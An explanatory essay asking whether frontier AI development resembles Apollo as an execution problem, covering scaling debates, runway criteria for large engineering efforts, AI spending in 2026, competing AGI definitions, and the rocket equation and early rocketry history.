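# Whether frontier AI development resembles executing a known plan like Apollo

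## The comparison between Apollo and AI

The American Apollo program put people on the Moon in 1969, eight years after President John F. Kennedy set the goal. Several large companies are now trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Some of the people who lead or study that effort have compared it with Apollo. When Kennedy set the goal, engineers already had the physics they needed to reach the Moon, and they mostly lacked the hardware and the money to build and test it. People disagree about whether the work that remains for AI researchers is of the same kind.

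On one view, frontier AI development resembles Apollo, and AI today is where spaceflight was in 1961. On this view, people already know the principles needed to build AGI, and what remains is to design, test, build and pay for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, describes this camp as believing that AGI needs no new paradigm, only "executing the current one at sufficient scale", with small improvements along the way.

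People who hold the other view think AGI still needs a conceptual breakthrough, meaning a new principle or method without which no amount of money or effort would be enough. They compare AI today to spaceflight before the rocket equation, which gives the change in speed a rocket can achieve based on its exhaust speed and the fraction of its mass that is fuel. Before the equation existed, a rich enthusiast could have paid for any number of experiments and still been unable to work out whether a given design would reach the Moon.

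Much of the argument is about scaling, which means improving AI models by making them larger and training them with more data and computing power, using much the same method. Sarma and colleagues call the question of whether scaling will be enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". Many researchers take a middle position, expecting scaling to keep improving models but also expecting to need better model designs. It isn't obvious whether a better design would count as a breakthrough or as ordinary engineering.

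### Apollo's goal and dates

Kennedy announced the goal to a joint session of Congress on 25 May 1961, near the end of a 46-minute speech that was mostly about competing with the Soviet Union. The Soviets had already put a satellite and then a man into orbit. The United States had so far responded with Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight, less than three weeks earlier, which did not reach orbit. Kennedy asked the country to commit itself to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth" before the decade was out. According to NASA's *President Kennedy Proposes Moon Landing Goal in Speech to Congress*, the effort that followed employed 400,000 Americans at one time.

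Apollo 11 took off on 16 July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July, eight years and eight weeks after the speech, and the crew came down in the Pacific on 24 July. NASA's *Apollo 11 Mission Overview* illustrates what working from known physics was like. Planners had scheduled four course corrections for the way to the Moon, and the crew needed only one, a three-second burn. The landing followed the plan less closely. Armstrong took partial manual control, steered to avoid a crater and set down about four miles from the predicted spot.

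Kennedy's goal was also easy to check. Either the astronauts came back from the Moon before 1970 or they didn't.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is built on a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers run examples through the network, measure its errors, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights so that the errors shrink. They don't write rules of grammar or chemistry into it by hand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most leading models now use a type of network called the transformer. Its "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that carry a sentence's meaning.

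The first big stage is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. It trains on billions or trillions of examples and picks up broad knowledge, because predicting a page of chemistry well requires some knowledge of chemistry. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Anthropic describes the training data for two of its 2026 models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is generated by algorithms or simulations.

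Pretraining produces a base model that has learned a great deal but is not yet much good at carrying out tasks. Developers then train it further, and one important method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Sometimes the score depends on which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code runs or the final answer is right, so developers can repeat the process a huge number of times without paying anyone to grade the work.

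Developers have also used this kind of training to get models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once proposed a sugar cube, while one that reasoned first checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

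The last step is to turn the model into an agent. Engineers use software to give it a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, then run it in a loop in which it plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and plans again. A user can then give it a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program, instead of only asking questions.

The balance between these stages has shifted. Bengio and colleagues write that for most of the past decade, progress came largely from bigger training runs. More recently, researchers have gained more from letting models process a problem for longer and from training them to reason in explicit steps. Someone who thinks AGI is an execution problem can call this change good engineering with familiar methods, since reinforcement learning is decades old. A doubter can answer that scaling alone evidently wasn't enough, since developers had to add something to it.

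### What counts as AGI

The likeness to Apollo is weak from the start because there is no agreed test for AGI. OpenAI's founding charter refers to systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Other definitions in the review by Sarma and colleagues set the bar at the best human professionals in virtually all cognitive tasks, or at a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability such as memory and reasoning. The paper that proposed the last definition scores GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 27% and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, at 57%.

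The wording of a question can change an AI forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labor, which sounds nearly the same, the median was 2116. Part of that gap may come from deployment, because a job is not automated until someone puts a machine to work in it. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capable system will first exist, while economists usually forecast when it will change the economy, so a 2030 date from the first group can be consistent with a 2045 date from the second.

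### Who has compared AI with Apollo

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, was drawing the comparison by 2015. *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015), written for the Royal Television Society, reports that he described DeepMind, which then had almost 150 research scientists, as an "Apollo programme for artificial intelligence" in a lecture at the British Museum on 4 November that year. He repeated the phrase in a lecture at Oxford the following February, when the company had about 200 scientists and engineers (Hassabis, 2016). IBTimes UK quotes him at a Google event presenting it as the company's founding idea.

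In the same British Museum lecture he put human-level AI "many decades away", so he was not predicting that it would keep to Apollo's schedule. He seems to have borrowed Apollo's ambition and its gathering of talent around one distant goal. At Oxford he discussed how to organize such a project, with the free-ranging research of a university and the focus and resources of a start-up. He also included a whole team devoted to benchmarks, because people pursuing a remote goal need nearer markers to judge whether they are heading the right way.

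Hassabis did claim to know the direction. Reinforcement learning was at the core of DeepMind's work, and he argued that solving all its problems would be enough for human-level intelligence, since animals and people learn that way. The argument is a reason to think a solution exists, but it includes no estimate of the work required. The two camps now disagree mostly about whether researchers can solve those problems. NASA had a different kind of evidence in 1961, because its engineers could calculate what a rocket had to do.

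The route has also changed since 2016. DeepMind's showpiece then was a program that learned Atari video games from raw pixels, and Hassabis held that a true thinking machine had to be grounded in a rich stream of sensory data. Today's language models learn first from enormous quantities of text, with reinforcement learning afterwards, so only part of the 2016 approach survived. McDowell (2026) reports that Hassabis, in a conversation at Stanford in June 2026, judged that the "broad arcs" of DeepMind's original plan had gone "unbelievably well". That may be fair, but the plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, which is broad enough to go well under almost any method.

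Two publications from 2020 used spaceflight to make a more cautious point. Brooks (2020), in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, compared the AI of the day to the airplane and human-level intelligence to the Moon, which no airplane will ever reach. Brooks, a roboticist, admitted that he already held this belief before he found the analogy. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone could tell when a project modelled on Apollo or the Manhattan Project, and on the same scale, could achieve AGI. They thought the field most likely needed more basic research first. Both pieces predate the reasoning models and most of the agents described above, so they are more useful for framing the question than for judging where AI stands now.

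### Why the answer changes the forecast

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a group of past cases they use to set a prior, which is the probability they give to something before weighing the specific evidence. The Apollo comparison is in effect a proposal about which reference class AGI belongs to. If it belongs with the Moon landing and the atomic bomb, a forecaster should start out expecting a fairly short wait once the project is funded. Levin and Maas count about three and a half years for the Manhattan Project and at most eight for Apollo.

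Those are two famous successes, though, and a reference class of only famous successes will make any project added to it look more likely to succeed. Levin and Maas also mention a much less famous project, the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American defense research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of what people would now call AGI. In their judgment, the agency had a very primitive understanding of what the goal involved and wrongly believed the goal was close enough to justify a big push. A forecaster who includes that project in the reference class should start with a lower prior probability of success.

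Sarma and colleagues attach rough dates to each position. People who think scaling the current approach will be enough tend to expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think it needs some targeted innovations tend to expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) will hit fundamental limits tend to expect it in the 2050s or later. These dates summarize what each camp believes and are not calculated. Still, a government that accepts the earliest dates has reason to spend urgently on safety now, while one that accepts the latest has more reason to worry about preparing too early and to spread its research money over several approaches to AI.

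The kind of problem predicts the length of the wait less reliably than those dates suggest. An execution problem can take a long time, as Apollo did even with 400,000 people working on it. Someone might find a missing idea next month, perhaps with the help of existing AI systems, or it might take fifty years. Believing that AGI needs a breakthrough is therefore a reason to spread a forecast over a wider range of dates, including some early ones, as well as to move its middle later.

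## How to tell when a goal is ready for a large engineering effort

To choose between the two views, a forecaster has to recognize an execution problem before anyone has finished executing it. Levin and Maas addressed this difficulty in a 2020 paper on how to identify what they call a runway, the period in which researchers have already made the key theoretical breakthroughs and have stated the remaining questions well enough for a massively funded engineering project to finish the job within a few years. During this period a government can finish sooner by spending more, whereas earlier nobody knows how to direct the extra money.

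Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1932 the American government could have spent 0.4%, 4% or 40% of the country's gross domestic product on military uses of nuclear physics, and it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because officials would not have known which factories to build. James Chadwick discovered the neutron only in 1932, and chemists in Berlin did not split the uranium atom until the end of 1938.

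Between 1932 and 1942 the problem gained what Levin and Maas call surface area, which is how far people can divide a problem into parts and work on them at the same time. A problem with little surface area may depend on a series of ideas from a few very good theorists, each building on the last, so a thousand extra researchers won't speed up the work much. In their account, AI had almost no surface area before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, because nobody had properly posed the problem. It would have the most once researchers had answered every scientific question and only had to build the hardware or feed in the data.

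### Where AI might stand

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought AI would most likely have a runway but had not yet reached it. Researchers might still have to discover some of the basic operations behind human thought, or they might be badly wrong about what intelligence is. In either case, making the models of that time larger would not be enough.

Another possibility was that AI was already on the runway. GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator of that year, might fall short of people only because it was too small. In that case, developers could reach AGI by adding far more weights, data and computing power, whether that took until GPT-5 or GPT-12. Levin and Maas acknowledged that scaling up would raise new theoretical problems, but ones that plenty of well-paid computer scientists could expect to solve. The execution camp now believes something close to this.

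There might also never be a runway. AI would keep improving without anyone seeing the route to AGI, until a single discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience, turned existing hardware and software into an AGI at almost no cost. Until then, an Apollo-style project would be useless. Levin and Maas thought this would be surprising, because the bomb, the Moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the great physics instruments all took large-scale engineering. But they drew those precedents from a list of large engineering projects, so the precedents were bound to have that in common. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open line, came from a few people in the 1970s and ran on existing computers. AI is also largely software, so the no-runway case probably deserves more weight than they gave it.

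### The six signs and the atomic bomb

Levin and Maas propose six signs that a goal is nearly ready for a large engineering effort. They admit the signs are vague, and point out that if anyone could make them fully concrete, the field would already know how close the goal was to being ready.

The most important sign is a list of sub-problems that would add up to the finished thing if separate teams solved them. Nobody could have written such a list for the atomic bomb in 1932. By 1942 physicists knew that they had to make enough of a suitable metal, either by separating a rare form of uranium from the common one or by breeding plutonium in a reactor, and then bring it together fast enough to explode. Such a list can evidently be good enough without being complete. In 1944 scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory found that their plutonium would start reacting too early in their planned gun-like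 design, so they had to squeeze the metal with shaped explosives instead. Levin and Maas include these explosive lenses among the bomb's road-mapped sub-problems, but the project had no plan to use them in 1942.

They also look for a production function, which would let a planner predict how much progress a given amount of money, computing power or other input will bring. The obvious candidate in AI is its scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and training data. The Manhattan Project's planners had nothing as good. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a report for the US Congress, puts the original estimate at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, about fifteen times as much.

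Capital intensity means that progress depends more on things money can buy than on discoveries. Doubling the number of separation plants roughly doubles the uranium produced, whereas hiring twice as many physicists does not double the discoveries. Parallel approaches also help, because the project can survive the failure of one. Stine writes that the Manhattan Project made both fuels because of doubts about how well each production method would work. Both fuels went into working bombs. Fast feedback lets a team correct its mistakes quickly. The Manhattan Project's feedback was only moderately fast, because scientists ran small experiments all the time but could not test a whole bomb until July 1945.

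The last sign is the behavior of people who know more than the public does. If leading labs admit that they wouldn't know how to spend a far bigger budget, the surface area is probably still small. If they suddenly seek and get one, it has probably grown. Levin and Maas don't mention it, but there is an example from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that Western physicists had gone to work on a weapon, and he wrote to Stalin.

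So the signs, apart from the production function, distinguish 1932 from 1942 well enough. But Levin and Maas had the bomb in mind when they drew up the list, so the bomb is an easy test of it, and a project that misjudged its readiness is a harder one.

### Strategic Computing

To an outsider in 1983, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative would have appeared to have several of the signs of readiness: sub-problems, parallel lines of work, expensive machines to buy and funding from a respected agency. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, computing power seemed to be holding AI back, and DARPA expected the armed forces to need machines thousands of times faster than any then possible. It therefore funded work on chips, computer architecture and AI software together, aiming to combine them in products the services could use. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer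 technology*, a review of a book about the program, lists robotic vehicles meant for the Army, software to help the Navy manage battles, and an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots.

The outsider would not have seen any evidence that the parts would add up to a machine that could think. The named applications owed a good deal to salesmanship. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Robert Kahn, who conceived the program, thought technical progress too uncertain for anyone to promise particular applications. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, promised them anyway, because such promises got money out of Washington. From outside, a plan that comes out of a budget negotiation can look a lot like one that comes out of science. In the opening chapter of *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history based partly on interviews with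 the people involved, Roland and Shiman write that Kahn saw the program as "a source of patronage for his professional family". Those who had worked on it at DARPA gave the two historians conflicting accounts of what it had been for, how it had run and what it had accomplished.

Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*, another review of the book, calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. Still, Strategic Computing is weaker evidence against big AI projects than it looks. Its $100 million a year was about 0.002% of American GDP, roughly one two-hundredth of Apollo's share at its peak, so it didn't show what an Apollo-sized effort would have achieved. DARPA may also have been right that computing power was the bottleneck, since today's AI depends on chips that are many thousands of times faster. But no budget in 1983 could have bought those chips, so an engineering sprint could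 not have reached the goal, whether the field lacked the right ideas or fast enough computers.

### The evidence of 2020 and the money since

Levin and Maas judged that AI was probably not ready, mainly because of how insiders were behaving. Almost none of the leading labs or researchers described AGI as fully worked out in theory, and even OpenAI avoided strong public claims that scaling would produce it. No lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple each had a research budget above $10 billion, so money was available to anyone who could make a convincing case. There were no persistent rumors of a secret government project. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million, a small sum by military standards.

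"Roadmap to a Roadmap" (2020) predicts that a real sprint to build artificial general intelligence would be ten to a hundred times larger than existing projects, and suggests that only a few of the richest governments could afford one. It bases the comparison on the Manhattan Project and Apollo, each of which took about 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020.

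Private companies have since far exceeded it. The company figures below are for capital spending, which is money for buildings, equipment and other long-lasting assets. They come from *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The shares of American GDP assume a total of about $32 trillion in 2026. Apollo's figures are from Stine.

| Spender | Spending in the year | Share of US GDP |
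|---|---|---|
| Apollo, peak year (1966) | $3 billion | 0.4% |
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | up to $205 billion | 0.6% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | about $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | up to $145 billion | 0.5% |
| The four companies together, 2026 | up to $740 billion | 2.3% |

In its peak year, Apollo took a share of GDP that would be about $128 billion today, and any one of the four companies may spend more than that this year. Over fourteen years, the whole program cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars, or roughly $150 billion now.

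The comparison makes the AI effort look larger than it is. The companies spend all over the world, so American GDP is only a convenient benchmark. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton notes that much of the AI investment in the United States went on imported goods, which reduced its net contribution to GDP. Much of the money also pays for things unrelated to AGI, including cloud computing, advertising systems, current AI products and, at Amazon, warehouses. Still, AGI would only have to account for a little over a sixth of the total to match Apollo's share. Nobody outside the companies can say whether it does, and even the companies may not be able to separate the spending clearly, since the same chips can serve today's customers and train next year's model.

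### Whether spending shows knowledge

If the lack of spending in 2020 was evidence that AI was not ready for a large engineering effort, then the spending in 2026 must be evidence that it is, though weaker evidence, because companies have other reasons to spend.

The more reasons companies have to spend heavily whether or not AGI is near, the less anyone can learn from their spending. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AGI is near, and that companies have a 90% chance of spending heavily if it is and a 50% chance if it isn't. Seeing heavy spending should then raise the forecast to about 44%, because 0.3 × 0.9 is about 44% of (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.5). Seeing no heavy spending should lower it to about 8%.

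Rivalry is one of those reasons. Levin and Maas describe how a government that thinks "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side" may start at once, while still unsure that the science is ready. Companies can reason the same way about losing customers, and Quiroz-Gutierrez uses Microsoft's accounts to illustrate how the need to keep up shapes their decisions. If four companies are spending heavily, some may be doing so because the others are, so their spending should not count as four separate judgments.

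The executives do seem to believe what they say. Of those four companies and SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, only Microsoft brought in more cash from its operations in the third quarter of 2026 than it spent on capital investment. Investors have been less confident. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of the spending plans and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Losing money on a bet shows that a company believed in it, as DARPA presumably did in 1983. To tell whether the company also had good grounds for that belief, an outsider would need to see what it predicted before spending and whether those predictions came true.

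It would also help to know what the money and people are for. Hassabis gave a partial answer for Google DeepMind in the Indian Institute of Science's *Fireside Chat* (February 2026). Roughly half of his team works on immediate priorities, including the Gemini models, which he considers the shortest path to AGI. The other half works on what he called "the next frontier", and he sees it as his job to protect its "blue sky research" from short-term demands. A lab that was certain it had the full list of sub-problems would have little use for blue-sky research on that scale. But Levin and Maas count parallel approaches as a good sign, and a rich lab might well fund alternatives even if it thought its main route would work.

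### A goal without an agreed finish line

Levin and Maas think a runway requires a goal about as clear as setting off an atomic bomb or landing a man on the Moon, because solving the sub-problems on a road map has to produce a definite result. According to Stine's report, the United States spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology research in the 35 years after the oil crises of the 1970s. This was more than it spent on Apollo, but observers have generally judged the results less successful. Stine attributes the difference partly to Apollo having one specific goal, while the energy programs had several that sometimes conflicted, such as commercial viability and protecting the environment. The energy money also came more slowly, peaking at only 0.1% of GDP, so vague goals don't explain the whole difference.

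Anyone with a radio could follow the Moon landing, but well-informed people disagree about whether AI developers have already reached AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he left it to users to decide whether the model met the definition. He was launching a product, which is a reason to discount his remark a little.

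Hassabis sets a higher bar. At the Indian Institute of Science, nearly seven months before GPT-6 Astra, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. He thought the systems of the day lacked some of these, including true creativity, continual learning and long-term planning. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he warned against using AGI as a marketing term. In February he thought AGI could be five to eight years off, according to IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026). Yet by October he had cut that to two or three years, which Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) puts at roughly 2028 or 2029.

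He has also proposed a test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge from before a cutoff in 1911, then see whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. The great merit of this "Einstein test" is that people could see a machine pass it. But it is an odd goal, because hardly any human physicist could have passed, so a system might fail and still do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Einstein had also published part of the idea, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, by 1907, so judges would have to decide how much of the rest was the machine's own work. Asking the system for a new theory of gravity would also reveal that there is one to find.

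Other researchers' views widen the range of possible dates for AGI. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived when models learned language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. Joscha Bach, who was working on AGI long before the companies adopted the term, thinks today's models don't qualify. In his view, a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do. Ben Goertzel, another veteran, has used GPT-6 Astra and says it only does things he could do himself, but faster. Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means, and Brockman and Hassabis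 may well agree about most of what Astra can do.

In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that building the bomb made sense as a milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion left no doubt about success and the weapon had immediate effects on the world. By contrast, they argued, people won't be able to tell when a system has become AGI, and its economic effects will take a long time to arrive because businesses and institutions are slow to change how they work.

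The point about slow effects does little to weaken the Apollo comparison, because the Moon landing was a clear milestone even though it had little immediate effect on how most people worked. The point about recognition is more serious. A defender of the comparison can reply that a lab doesn't need to agree with anyone about what "AGI" means. It can pick a narrower target that it knows how to check, such as a system that carries out all of the lab's own research without help, and organize a project around that. This seems right, but it makes "AGI is an execution problem" a claim about one particular target. The claim could be true of an automated researcher and false of a machine that passes the Einstein test.

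### What "80 percent of the way" would mean

Estimates of progress toward AGI depend almost entirely on how AGI is defined. By Agüera y Arcas's standard, the field reached 100% years ago. The Einstein test gives no percentage, since a system either produces general relativity or doesn't. Under the definition that divides AGI into ten mental abilities, GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%.

The trend in these scores is a poor basis for predicting when a model will reach 100%. The total rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). At that pace a later model would reach 100% early in 2029, but only if every point takes about the same effort, and there is no reason to expect that. Both models scored zero on one of the ten abilities, storing new long-term memories, so the trend in the total doesn't show how long that ability will take. The remaining points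 might come quickly if it needs only engineering, but if it needs an idea that nobody has had, the field could reach 90% and stay there for decades.

Even with an agreed end point, a planner would therefore need to know what kind of work was left. When Kennedy proposed a Moon landing, NASA had barely begun, measured by the hours or distances its astronauts had flown, but its engineers could already describe most of what they had to build.

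## What was known about reaching the Moon in 1961

NASA's engineers could describe the machine so early because they could calculate what it had to do. Most of the calculation depends on one short formula, the rocket equation. Working through it shows what people mean when they say that the principles of a goal are known.

### The rocket equation

A rocket moves by throwing gas out of its back end. Suppose that a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass δm of gas at a speed vₑ, measured relative to the rocket. The rocket must gain as much momentum (mass times speed) in one direction as the gas gains in the other, so its own speed rises by vₑ × δm/m. Since m shrinks as the tanks empty, the last kilogram of gas adds far more speed than the first. Adding up all these small gains, from full tanks to empty ones, gives:

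Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

Δv, or delta-v, is the rocket's total change in speed, and vₑ is its exhaust speed. m₀ is the rocket's mass with full tanks, m₁ is its mass with empty tanks, and m₀/m₁ is called the mass ratio. The natural logarithm of the mass ratio, ln(m₀/m₁), is the power to which e, about 2.718, must be raised to get that ratio. The formula ignores gravity and air resistance, so engineers add an allowance for both to the delta-v a mission requires.

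The rocket equation does not include the rocket's size. A rocket ten times as heavy, with the same engines and proportions, can carry ten times as much but goes no faster. To make it go faster, an engineer has to increase the exhaust speed or the mass ratio, and can calculate the required increase with only a table of logarithms.

### Why a Moon rocket needs stages

A rocket needs a delta-v of about 9.4 km/s to reach low Earth orbit from the ground and about 12.5 km/s to get onto a path to the Moon, according to the interactive calculator *The Rocket Equation*. jtauber's *Rocket equation* gives typical exhaust speeds of 3.0 km/s for engines that burn kerosene with liquid oxygen and 4.4 km/s for engines that burn liquid hydrogen instead.

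Rearranging the formula gives a mass ratio of e to the power Δv/vₑ. For a kerosene rocket going to the Moon, the ratio is 64.5, so propellant (the fuel and its oxygen) would have to make up 98.4% of the launch weight. For a hydrogen rocket, the ratio is about 17 and propellant's share is 94%. The astronaut Don Pettit, whose calculations appear in Space.com's *If Earth Were 50 Percent Larger, We Might Be Stuck Here*, takes 96% as the practical limit, which rules out the kerosene rocket. The hydrogen rocket is within the limit, but the remaining 6% has to cover the tanks, the engines and a spacecraft with enough propellant of its own to land and come home.

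Even that is optimistic. A more cautious assumption is that tanks and engines make up a tenth of a rocket's weight when it is full of propellant. Its mass ratio then cannot exceed 10, even with no payload, which limits its change in speed to 4.4 × ln 10, or about 10.1 km/s. Such a single-stage hydrogen rocket could just about put itself into orbit, but it could not reach the Moon, however much money was spent on making it bigger.

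A rocket can shed weight as it flies if it is built in stages, each with its own tanks and engines, and drops each stage when it is empty. *Fueling Up* (Tyson 2005) describes how Apollo's craft got smaller and lighter at each stage, so the remaining fuel could accelerate it more.

The gains in speed from the stages add up. Suppose a rocket has three stages and burns kerosene in the first and hydrogen in the other two, like the Saturn V that NASA eventually built. If all three stages have the same mass ratio r, then 3.0 ln r + 4.4 ln r + 4.4 ln r has to equal 12.5, so r is about 2.9. Each stage now has to burn only 65% of the weight it starts with. If tanks and engines make up a tenth of each stage's own weight, about 27% is left for everything above it. After three stages, about 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27, or 2%, of the launch weight is left for the spacecraft.

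Communications of the ACM puts the Saturn V's launch weight at 6.1 million pounds, and 2% of that is 122,000 pounds. The Apollo 11 spacecraft weighed about 100,000 pounds, so a few lines of arithmetic, with round numbers and a guess about the tanks, come within about a quarter of the right answer. The choice of fuel also mattered. By the same arithmetic, kerosene in all three stages would leave less than 0.5% of the launch weight for the spacecraft, so the rocket would have to be more than four times as heavy to carry the same spacecraft.

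### Before anyone did the calculation

People had been imagining the trip for centuries. The space historian John Logsdon describes some early proposals in *Planning for a Lunar Journey*. The astronomer Johannes Kepler used supernatural means in a story published in 1634. Cyrano de Bergerac was perhaps the first to suggest rockets, in 1656, although his hero also tries to rise into the sky with bottles of dew, which the morning sun draws upward. As late as 1901, H. G. Wells sent his travelers up in a sphere coated with a substance that blocked gravity. Rockets, the right method, had been among the proposals for about 250 years by then, but readers had no way of telling that they were better than the alternatives.

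Jules Verne came closer in *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865), in which an American gun club raises money around the world and fires three men at the Moon from a cannon 900 feet long. Verne's launch speed of 12,000 yards (11 km) per second was about right, because astronomers already understood gravity well enough to calculate it. But to reach that speed within 900 feet, his passengers would have to accelerate at more than 20,000 times the force of gravity, which would kill them instantly. Even at ten times gravity, which is barely tolerable, the barrel would have to be over 600 km long, so spending more money on a bigger gun would not have solved the problem.

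Logsdon thinks Verne's novel, despite its mistake, influenced all three of the great pioneers of modern rocketry: Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia, Robert Goddard in the United States and Hermann Oberth in Germany. Oberth said it started him thinking about rockets for space travel.

The rocket equation also needed no new physics. It follows from laws of motion that Isaac Newton published in 1687, and the British mathematician William Moore had worked out the motion of rockets by 1813, with weapons in mind. The missing step was to connect that mathematics with spaceflight. According to Logsdon, Tsiolkovsky had derived the fundamental laws of rocketry by 1898. He published them in 1903 in an article that also proposed liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen as propellants. Someone surveying the field in 1865 could therefore have concluded that a trip to the Moon needed an unknown principle, even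 though the principle was already in print.

### From the equation to the first person in orbit

| Step | Date | Years since the step before | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsiolkovsky publishes the equation and applies it to spaceflight | 1903 | | |
| Goddard flies the first liquid-fuel rocket | March 1926 | 23 | about 0.03 km/s |
| The German V-2 reaches the edge of space | October 1942 | 16½ | about 1.5 km/s |
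| The Soviet Union puts the satellite Sputnik into orbit | October 1957 | 15 | about 8 km/s |
| Yuri Gagarin orbits the Earth | April 1961 | 3½ | about 8 km/s |
| Apollo 11 lands on the Moon | July 1969 | 8 | about 11 km/s |

Goddard's rocket flew for two and a half seconds and rose about 41 feet. This showed that a liquid-fuel engine could lift itself off the ground, which mattered because liquid fuels offered higher exhaust speeds than gunpowder. In the same decade, Oberth independently worked out many of the same ideas as Tsiolkovsky. Oberth's books led enthusiasts to found a German rocket society, and in the early 1930s the German army took over its experiments, which became the basis for the V-2.

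After the Second World War, the US Army brought Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2's development, and more than a hundred of his colleagues to the United States. The Soviet Union captured parts, plans and some of the technicians. Both governments wanted missiles that could carry nuclear warheads between continents, and a rocket that powerful can nearly put a satellite into orbit. Satellites and astronauts followed quickly once both governments were paying for such missiles.

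Reaching the Moon was not yet a matter of execution in 1903, even though the governing equation was in print. People knew which way to go, but Tsiolkovsky could not have listed the sub-problems that would add up to a Moon rocket, and an Apollo-sized budget would have been hard to spend. Before the V-2 could fly, engineers had to find out how to pump propellant into a combustion chamber at high pressure, keep the chamber from melting and steer the rocket where the air was too thin for fins. In Levin and Maas's terms, the runway probably began with the V-2, or even later.

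Jatan's *Rocket equation 101* estimates that reaching Earth orbit takes about 50% more delta-v (change in velocity) than going from there to a landing on the Moon. By that measure, Gagarin had completed the hardest part of the journey in April 1961. But his capsule weighed only about five tons, and his rocket did not have to carry a second rocket for the rest of the trip.

### What NASA knew by May 1961

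A NASA committee had adopted a Moon landing as the agency's long-range goal in June 1959, almost two years before Kennedy did. In October 1960 George Low, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, set up a small group to work out how to do it. Its report of 7 February 1961, which NASA's *Project Apollo* reprints, is the best single record of what the agency thought it knew. The group concluded that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required" for safe human flight to the Moon, but added that nobody could yet foresee all the major problems.

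The orbital mechanics needed to reach the Moon had been worked out long before 1961, but some of NASA's engineers still had to learn it. When William Michael and his colleagues at NASA's Langley laboratory began working on lunar trajectories in the late 1950s, they knew how to navigate in the air but knew nothing about navigating in space. According to Hansen's *Enchanted Rendezvous* (1999), the only useful book Michael could find in the laboratory's library was a 1914 introduction to celestial mechanics. He and a few associates taught themselves from it and were soon calculating possible paths to the Moon with slide rules and early electronic computers.

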